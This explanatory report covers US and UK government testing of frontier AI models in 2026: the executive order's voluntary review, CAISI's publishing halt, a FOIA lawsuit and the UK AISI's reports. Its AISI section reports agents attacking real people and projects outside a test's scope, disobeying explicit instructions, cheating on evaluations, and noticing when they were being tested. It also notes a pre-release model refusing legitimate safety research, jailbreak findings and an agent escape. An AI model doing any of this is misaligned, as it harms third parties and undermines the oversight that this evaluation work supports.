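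The government issued the directive, but Anthropic decided to switch the models off for everyone to make sure no foreign national could use them. The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A company with such controls might have been able to keep serving Americans.

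Commerce kept the export controls in place for 18 days. They can't count as a delay under Executive Order 14409, because the directive arrived ten days after the order, when agencies still had until August to design the framework, and the model had already launched. The episode, if anything, strengthens the case for a thorough review before release. If testers had found the jailbreak a month earlier, Anthropic could have fixed it, or disputed its importance, before customers depended on the model.

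### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration turned to the companies' own controls on 29 September, when Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

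Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems, and to set up an internal team to check the monitoring. An outside auditor or evaluator would also assess these controls, and a committee of the company's board would receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, including its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

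Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a shift from the government scrutiny planned in June towards corporate "self-policing". The Accord did not repeal the June order, so both can operate together. None of the Accord's four commitments gives officials a model to test or sets a waiting period before release. The auditors would examine a company's controls, not test what a particular model can do.

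On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the Accord, and the president's science advisers are to write a report on cybersecurity risks, biosecurity risks and the control of models.

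The Force's early plans concern incidents more than releases. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to a White House account that Stan cites, the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a company would face for reporting late.

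The Force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for the Accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published the next day, quotes the White House statement. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would put their controls into practice. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, a weaker promise than the one on auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the same dates. None of these deadlines is for publishing an auditor's findings or releasing a model.

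### Is a voluntary review a licence in practice?

Under Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, a developer can release a model without a review and face no penalty. A developer that takes part in a review does not need permission to release its model, whatever the testers find. The Congressional Research Service considers this a possible weakness because major developers could opt out and leave gaps in coverage.

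Sacks worried about how such a system would develop. Taft's lawyers think participation may become an industry norm and that the classified benchmark may shape later regulation or government purchasing. If so, a developer that refused a review could lose government contracts without breaking any rule. Officials also help choose the trusted partners, so they have some influence over who gets a powerful model first.

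Some people who otherwise support the order worry about the discretion it gives officials. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a step in the right direction but told O'Brien that the NSA director's freedom to choose models could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed the testing, said he would watch for attempts to use it to make companies change their products or terms of service. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders could not easily tell whether the NSA director had applied it evenly.

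Frazier and Rozenshtein answer that these dangers are worse without a written process. Officials were already deciding case by case who could use Mythos, which Kahn described as "a kind of ad hoc licensing". If the order had been cancelled, the government would still have had that influence but would have used it through private contacts, with no stable rules for a company to cite.

The June suspension supports their argument. The clause against mandatory licensing limits only what section 3 authorises, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. Commerce could therefore stop Fable 5 ten days after the president had disclaimed any preclearance requirement, and changing the length of the voluntary review would not have prevented the suspension.

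Anthropic was in one respect worse off than a licensed company. A drug company can normally rely on an approval until new evidence of harm appears, and it knows which agency will decide and on what grounds. Anthropic had worked with the government before launch and still lost the right to serve foreign users within days, on evidence it had received only verbally. Two days before the directive, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, LBC reported, but it said the directive did not follow principles of fair, fact-based regulation.

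On this evidence, the voluntary review is not a licence, but developers have reasons beyond the order to cooperate with it. The government can still restrict a company's exports and cancel its contracts if it turns down a review. The clearest test would be for a developer to refuse a review, release a model as capable as Mythos, and see whether Commerce intervened, but few companies would want to try this. By late June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation.

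## Why did US government evaluators stop publishing, and can the secrecy be challenged?

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of AI models in June 2026 because White House officials told it to. Even before then, it had published detailed reports on only a handful of its more than 40 evaluations.

### What the centre published before June 2026

The centre wrote its two fullest reports on American models jointly with its British counterpart in late 2024. The report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 28 days after the model's launch, and the one on OpenAI's o1 came out 13 days after launch. Testers had examined both models before release, and the reports described the tests, the scores and the limits of the methods.

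After Trump returned to office, the centre's detailed reports covered Chinese models. The first, published at the end of September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The report included the American models only for comparison, so readers learned much less about the dangers of each one. The public tended to learn of findings about American products from their developers. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI described security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user.

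Differences in access explain part of this imbalance. DeepSeek had put its models online for anyone to download, so CAISI could test them without permission or confidentiality terms. CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, and it could lose that cooperation by publishing a harsh report. The imbalance also suited an administration that wanted to show American AI was ahead. But the reports on DeepSeek gave Americans little help in judging the American models they mostly use.

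NIST, the centre's parent agency, had held back safety research before. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI, ran a two-day red-teaming exercise at a computer security conference in Virginia. According to MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), the teams found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. One participant said that prompts in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi and Telugu worked especially well at getting Llama, Meta's openly available model, to give instructions for joining extremist groups.

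The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance for companies, and the teams found some of its risk categories too unclear to use. NIST finished a report near the end of the Biden administration but had not published it by August 2025. MPost attributes this to possible conflicts with the new administration's policies. Some participants also suspected political reasons, but none of them had an official explanation. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar exercise, although NIST had still not published the results of the first one.

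### Who stopped the reports?

The best account of the June instruction is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies.

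A pause on those terms has no clear end. The White House finished the order's testing framework around 1 August, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre was still not publishing. Officials may count later work, such as talks with companies, as part of carrying out the order.

Some administration officials objected because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they were upset that Cairncross was gaining influence over it. OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for giving it more resources and responsibilities. A White House spokeswoman responded that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the entire administration was working closely together.

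Other signs suggested that the centre was losing influence. White House officials had told it to take down a May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. A national security memo from early June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

On this evidence, a struggle over who controls testing explains the halt better than a wish to speed up releases. The instruction did not shorten any test or remove any obstacle to a launch. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, but his complaint was about testing by any agency, not about reports. Industry pressure is also a poor explanation, since OpenAI wanted the centre strengthened. The company had worked with CAISI since the Biden administration and may have preferred a familiar civilian agency to the intelligence services.

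Security worries after Claude Mythos Preview probably mattered as well. They would justify withholding the details of a hacking test, but they are a weaker reason to withhold all model assessments, including those of Chinese models that anyone can download.

### The centre after the halt

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House had forced out a director of the centre in April, days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was filling in as director.

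Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, because a better-funded centre could run better tests and still be unable to publish the results. The former officials gave no example of the White House changing a finding, but without public reports, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did.

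The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This small budget would limit its publishing even if the White House lifted the ban.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until 1 August to write the voluntary framework for reviewing models. A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune on 4 August that several technology companies had travelled to Washington that day to review the current draft. The government has more freedom to withhold a draft than a rule it is applying, so it matters whether the text was final. Forlini also reported that the White House had no plans to make the framework public.

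The Next Web reported in August that the tests and the thresholds for covered models were classified, but the framework itself was not. A White House official said that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. That is a reason to keep the tests secret, but it does not obviously apply to the procedure around them.

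### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions. On 7 August it sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to four agencies: Cairncross's office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls.

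The group asked for the framework's full text and legal authority, and the names of the companies taking part or under consideration. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities.

Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer. Protect Democracy asked for faster handling, which the law allows when there is an urgent need to inform the public. Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to find and review the records. In March it had affirmed its commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure" in its first proposed FOIA rules, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not answer the request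 for faster handling within the 10 days the law allows. The science office asked the group to resubmit its request by another route.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline for the first requests. Its *Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and each release was likely to be subject to rules that outsiders could not read. Congress also had to decide by 30 September whether to extend a law that shields companies from liability when they share cybersecurity information, and GOLD EAGLE depends on that protection. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order faster handling in the meantime.

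The lawsuit got a quick response. By mid-September the science office had produced 132 pages, but it had redacted nearly all of the text. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of page after page of grey boxes. Marcus learned almost nothing from the documents except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

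On 15 September the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four categories. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Agreements in FOIA cases usually settle which records an agency will search for and by when, and the agency can still claim exemptions afterwards.

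### What did the government withhold?

The government's letter included an index of the withheld records, known as a Vaughn index after a 1973 court case. It describes each record and gives the legal reason for withholding it, so the requester can dispute the reason without seeing the record. The table lists the four categories of the narrowed request alongside the records in the index.

| Requested | Record in the index | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
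|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Documents identifying the trusted partners | 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE | Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| Terms of GOLD EAGLE given to AI companies | None | 0 | None |

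The pages add up to 60. The index gives one page number to two entries, so counting the entries separately gives 61. The 132 pages from September are a separate set, which the science office did release, with redactions.

The index shows that the framework is only seven pages long. The messages about trusted partners begin five weeks before the framework's date, so the government was clearing organisations for early access before it had finished writing the rules. The earliest messages may concern Mythos 5, which the government at first restored only to selected partners after the June suspension, or new OpenAI models, which OpenAI agreed in late June to limit to government-vetted partners. The index describes the partners as cleared for access to "a covered model", so officials had apparently applied that label to at least one model by September.

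### Do the exemptions fit the records?

The government relied on four of FOIA's nine exemptions:

- Exemption 1 protects information that the government has classified for national security.
- Exemption 3 protects information that another law requires the government to keep secret.
- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information supplied by companies and others outside the government.
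- Exemption 5 protects some internal communications, including legal advice, discussions before a decision and communications with the president.

The agencies must prove that an exemption applies. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that an agency can win on its own written statements if they justify the secrecy in "reasonably specific detail" and show that the withheld information falls within the exemption. Other evidence in the case must not contradict the statements, and there must be no signs of bad faith.

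The government has a strong case for withholding the draft executive order. The draft dates from three days after Trump called off the first signing and nine days before he signed the final version. Exemption 5 exists so that officials and their lawyers can discuss such drafts candidly. But the government identified this draft as its only record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Either the agencies never wrote a final document explaining that authority, or their search did not find it.

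Exemption 4 fits the names in the 28 messages. The government says it drew up the partner lists from confidential customer lists, which Cairncross's office had received for national security purposes. Withholding all 46 pages is harder to justify, because FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material. With the names removed, a message might still show which model it concerned and how many organisations the government had cleared. The government also claims Exemption 1 for these messages, so it may argue that those details are classified too.

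The public would learn most from the seven-page framework, and the government's case for withholding that record looks weakest. An official acknowledged in August that it was not classified, but according to the October letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The government may have classified the framework since August, which its rules allow even after someone has requested a document, though under stricter conditions. Or the seven pages may include some of the classified thresholds, in which case the government would have to explain why it can't black them out and release the rest.

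Exemption 3 looks like a poor fit for the framework. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies share. The act could cover some of what developers tell the government, but the government wrote the framework itself.

Whether Exemption 5 applies depends partly on whether the framework is finished. In NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck (1975), the Supreme Court held that the protection for internal deliberation does not extend to an agency's effective law and policy. If officials are using the framework to review models, Protect Democracy can argue that it is effective policy. The government could answer that the text was still a draft, but the White House had called it complete. The government could also claim the separate protection for presidential communications, though it would have to explain why a text that companies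 have seen still needs that protection.

Protect Democracy may still lose. Judges often defer to the government on national security. In September 2025, a Washington court upheld Exemptions 1 and 3 for intelligence records, relying partly on the index (Department of Justice, 2025). A sworn statement that the framework is properly classified would carry more weight than an unnamed official's remark to a reporter. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

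### Tests, partner names and rules

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Publishing hacking tests could help attackers and let developers prepare their models for the tests. A list of trusted partners would show thieves where to find an unreleased model. *New AI Executive Order*, the law firm Jenner & Block's advice to AI companies, calls the order's confidentiality protections critical for developers who worry about disclosure requests. The review is voluntary, so a developer that doubted those protections could refuse it.

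Protect Democracy's complaint does not ask for the tests and expressly excludes classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds. The risk of exposing test content therefore justifies withholding at most the parts of the framework that describe tests, if there are any. The confidentiality of partner names is a broader reason for withholding, since it applies to 28 of the 30 records, but it does not cover the criteria for choosing partners, which the framework may contain.

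Secrecy also does little to stop developers from gaming the framework, because selected developers have already seen it. Those who haven't include members of Congress, independent evaluators and smaller AI companies. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the response to the Hugging Face attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. OpenAI and METR both published long reports within about six weeks. Researchers trying to prevent another escape could use those reports, but they can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

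Protect Democracy's other main worry is favouritism. Its request cites a Wall Street Journal article on President Trump's close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes, and the group is concerned that money could affect how the government treats AI companies. It gives no example of a company that bought early access or a gentler review, but outsiders can't rule this out without comparing the criteria with the names of those who got access.

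Releasing the framework would solve only part of this problem. A rejected company could compare its case with the criteria and complain. But checking whether officials had treated everyone alike would also require the names, which are the part of the record with the strongest case for confidentiality. A congressional committee could check privately, but the public would then have to trust the committee.

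Protect Democracy sometimes overstates the government's power. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for the group that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. But the review is voluntary, and the June suspension was based on export-control law instead. The argument for publishing the rules holds without the stronger claim, because a bank that has to wait months for a model its competitor already has is worse off even if the review that chose the competitor was voluntary.

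### Could a court act in time?

FOIA requests and lawsuits can take much longer than the time between two model releases. The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Lawsuits can take years. In a case that began in 2022, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado was still handling a dispute over parts of eight pages of emails in 2025, although the two sides had agreed to pause the case for about eight months.

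The October refusal came 84 days after Protect Democracy's first request, which is fast by those standards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those 84 days. If a judge orders the government to release the framework in 2027, the public will learn which rules applied in 2026, but the agencies may have replaced them by then.

The need to deploy quickly is no reason for the government to withhold the framework. The agencies have already written it, so publishing its seven pages would take almost no time from testing, and no developer would have to delay a launch. Naming the participating companies could embarrass some of them, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already publicly welcomed the order.

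Even if Protect Democracy won everything it asked for, CAISI's test results would stay secret, because the group asked about rules, participants and legal authority and did not send its request to NIST. Getting the centre's unpublished assessments would take a separate request. The government could probably withhold much of what developers had supplied in confidence, and the results of hacking tests if it had classified them. Withholding an assessment of a Chinese model that CAISI had downloaded from the internet would be harder to justify.

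## How does the UK's AI Security Institute decide what to publish?

No law specifies what the AI Security Institute (AISI) must publish. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It aims to publish where sensitivities allow, so it decides case by case whether to publish a report.

AISI has still published more about named American models than the US government has. It kept publishing in 2026 after White House officials told CAISI to stop. In July, AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The evaluation found that K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking.

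### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

Evaluations of a single named model are a small part of what the AI Security Institute publishes. Its list of posts also includes free testing software, research on jailbreaks and advice to other evaluators.

AISI publishes some of its findings only in aggregate. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass and that protection varied across companies. It also said that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a sign that safeguards were improving. The announcement did not name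 the companies with weaker protection, so customers could not use it to choose a safer product.

AISI keeps its methods confidential to stop developers from gaming its tests, but privacy mattered more in its investigation of a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts, while a larger group could read versions with sensitive information removed. AISI also arranged to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. The public got short excerpts with names blacked out.

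Developers learn of AISI's findings before the public does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published at launch, used results from an early version of an AISI test, weeks before AISI published its own report. In the Mythos 5 investigation, AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings as they worked, and Anthropic published a separate analysis. Neither case shows that a developer could edit an AISI report. But advance knowledge gives a company time to prepare its response, and it let OpenAI choose how AISI's early results on Astra were first presented.

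### How soon do the reports appear?

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. They published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 late that year. AISI's list of posts has no later joint report on an unreleased American model.

The table gives the publication lag for five models. It also includes two that AISI tested without publishing a report on the tests.

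| Model | Release | AISI's report | Lag | Tested before release? | What AISI published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days | Yes, with the US institute | Detailed report on tests, scores and limits |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days | Yes, with the US institute | Detailed report on tests, scores and limits |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 2 days | Yes | Post on whether the model follows its intended goals |
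| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | By 20 April 2026 | 13 days at most | Yes | Summary of hacking tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | None on the pre-release tests | None | Yes | Nothing separate; Anthropic's system card credits some findings to AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days | Yes | Technical report on one kind of behaviour |

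All five lags are four weeks or less, which is quick for a government body. But a report published quickly may also be brief. AISI posted its first findings on Opus 4.5 within two days, while the technical report took more than four months. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The tests found no confirmed sabotage, although the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research.

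AISI used at least part of the 25 days after Astra's launch to improve its test. In the early version, Astra could often tell that its surroundings were simulated, and AISI's tools sometimes missed remarks where it said so. The testers then made the simulation more realistic and found better ways to detect such remarks. Their report cites a news article they looked up on 10 September, a week after the launch, so they were still working on the report then. The figures from the improved test probably came too late to affect OpenAI's decision to release the model.

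AISI can also publish its findings on one kind of risk before its findings on another. It did not publish its results for Astra on its hardest hacking test until 1 December, 89 days after the model's release.

### What the 2026 reports disclosed

AISI's April report on Claude Mythos Preview was a summary, and AISI gave no reason for its brevity. It covered the 32-step simulated attack, which the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and smaller puzzles that each test one hacking skill. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It failed to complete an attack on a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this didn't show Mythos was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems.

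Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that AISI had early access to the model and had tested the same skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with older systems. Such comparisons go out of date quickly, and anyone still relying on the April report after mid-May would have underestimated the model. In mid-May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network in 3 of 10.

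The scores can also be hard to compare between reports. In its report on GPT-5.5, which Digital Today dates to 30 April, AISI gave that model 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's earlier report gave Mythos Preview 73%, which would place it ahead of GPT-5.5. AISI most likely used a different set of tasks for each report.

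The August report was about an AISI evaluation that went wrong. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

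AISI discovered the incident on 28 July and disclosed it on 4 August, the day Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Before disclosing it, AISI notified GitHub, the code-sharing site the agents had used, and other affected parties. In its report, AISI was frank about its own mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which was common practice, but had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. In some runs, a faulty instruction had also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within its limits. OpenAI published its own account of the runs and noted that nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet.

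AISI had published a warning sign four days before the agents began attacking real targets. On 21 July, it reported that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations by doing something forbidden or outside the task's scope. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI admitted that, as models improved, it had been too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access.

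In October, AISI published a follow-up based on simulated replays of the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's notes to add evidence that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Even after 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often continued even though they stated that the attack would harm real people when asked directly.

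The incident also gave AISI the idea for the test it used on GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking challenges, each run five times. The assigned target was very hard to break into, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI was testing whether the model would attack software projects unrelated to its task. Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

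Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In ten scenarios that AISI had picked because they led to attacks by Astra most often, the model attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the model attacked in 4 of 49.

Choosing scenarios in this way could have made Astra look worse than the older models, but those ten scenarios account for only about 5 of the 29 percentage points. A more serious problem is that Astra pointed out signs of a simulation more often than the older models and sometimes gave them as its reason for attacking, so it might behave better when the targets are real. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. Souly and colleagues reply that Astra broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real, and that it sometimes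 attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

The finding matters because OpenAI had described Astra at launch as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Both results could be right, since ordinary coding tasks rarely include an almost impossible hacking challenge. But a customer who read only the system card's summary would not have expected AISI's result.

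AISI's December report covered a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of AISI's caveats, including that there were no human defenders and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Alongside the report, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice for organisations on how to respond to the danger.

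### Could an information request obtain more?

Anyone can ask for AISI's unpublished material under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The request goes to the science department, which normally has 20 working days to answer. Some of the Act's exemptions are absolute. The others are "qualified", which means the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

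| Exemption | What it protects | What it might cover at AISI | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections 22 and 22A | Information due for publication, and continuing research | Results for a forthcoming report | Qualified |
| Section 23 | Information from or about listed security bodies | The NCSC's advice on the design of tests | Absolute |
| Section 24 | National security | Detailed results of hacking or weapons tests | Qualified |
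| Section 31 | The prevention of crime | A working jailbreak | Qualified |
| Section 36 | The effective conduct of public affairs | Records whose release might end a developer's cooperation | Qualified for a government department |
| Section 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | A developer's technical documents | Absolute, though courts allow a public-interest defence |
| Section 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Scores that could hurt a developer's sales | Qualified |

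Section 23 could apply to much of AISI's work. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which is on the Act's list of security bodies. The NCSC helped review the network's security in the December test, so the department could withhold the NCSC's comments without weighing the public interest.

AISI's own scores should be harder to withhold than a developer's documents, because section 41 covers only information the department obtained from someone else, and AISI produced the scores itself. The department could claim under section 43 that a bad score would damage the developer's business, but it would have to weigh that damage against the public's interest in knowing how a product used by millions had performed in a government test. The case for disclosure is weaker for a model that never went on sale.

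Because AISI depends on developers' goodwill, a minister could conclude under section 36 that releasing results against one developer's wishes would make others withhold their models, and that could justify refusing a request. A department can also refuse under section 22 if it plans to publish the results and keeping to its own timetable is reasonable. A requester who disagrees can ask the department to review its decision, then complain to the Information Commissioner and appeal to a tribunal. By the time that process ends, AISI may have published the results, or the developer may have replaced the model.

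### Does dependence on developers shape the reports?

Critics of voluntary testing argue that an evaluator without legal powers will test and publish only what developers allow. AISI's reports give this some support. Through October 2026, every model named in its list of posts was either made by Anthropic or OpenAI or available for anyone to download. Yet AISI announced a closer research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Perhaps AISI tested unreleased Google models and kept the results private, or perhaps Google gave it less access. Outsiders can't tell, because ministers won't say which models AISI has had access to.

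Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the most troubling case, because the government would neither confirm nor deny a peer's claim that AISI had got around the models' safeguards before launch. A published report could have settled whether the claim was true. The government may have stayed silent because details of a jailbreak would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why AISI could not say whether it had found one and whether Anthropic had fixed it.

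Defenders of the voluntary system can point to how much access AISI gets. As a self-described "trusted testing partner", AISI can switch off filters that protect the public versions of models. For the Astra tests, OpenAI also let it read the model's full reasoning, which is how AISI found that Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack. A legal power to inspect models might not have secured such detailed access as quickly.

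AISI has also published findings that developers would not have welcomed, and the developers kept working with it. After the August report on Mythos 5, AISI tested newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, with their cyber filters off and their full reasoning visible. After the September report on Astra, it published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards in the public version. This is evidence that critical reports don't drive developers away, though it comes from only two companies. Both had recently disclosed similar incidents in their own tests, so AISI's findings were less surprising. A report on a model's hacking skill can also serve as advertising, which may make a company more willing to tolerate criticism of its model's behaviour.

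Developers' control over timing is harder to defend. AISI discovered its July incident 37 days before Astra's launch, which was too little time to turn the incident into a finished test. OpenAI set the launch date, and AISI had no power to ask for another month.

The UK's current proposals address access more than publication. If Parliament passes the inspection clause that ministers tabled in October, a developer could no longer end an evaluation by refusing to take part. The Commons committee's proposed regulator could delay a launch to allow more testing. The regulator would be separate from AISI, so the institute could remain a technical partner to developers, although they might share less with it if they expected its findings to reach the regulator. Neither proposal would oblige the government to publish its findings. With these measures alone, a future model like Mythos 5 could undergo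 a longer, compulsory test and still be released without a public report.

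## What do EU regulators see that the public does not?

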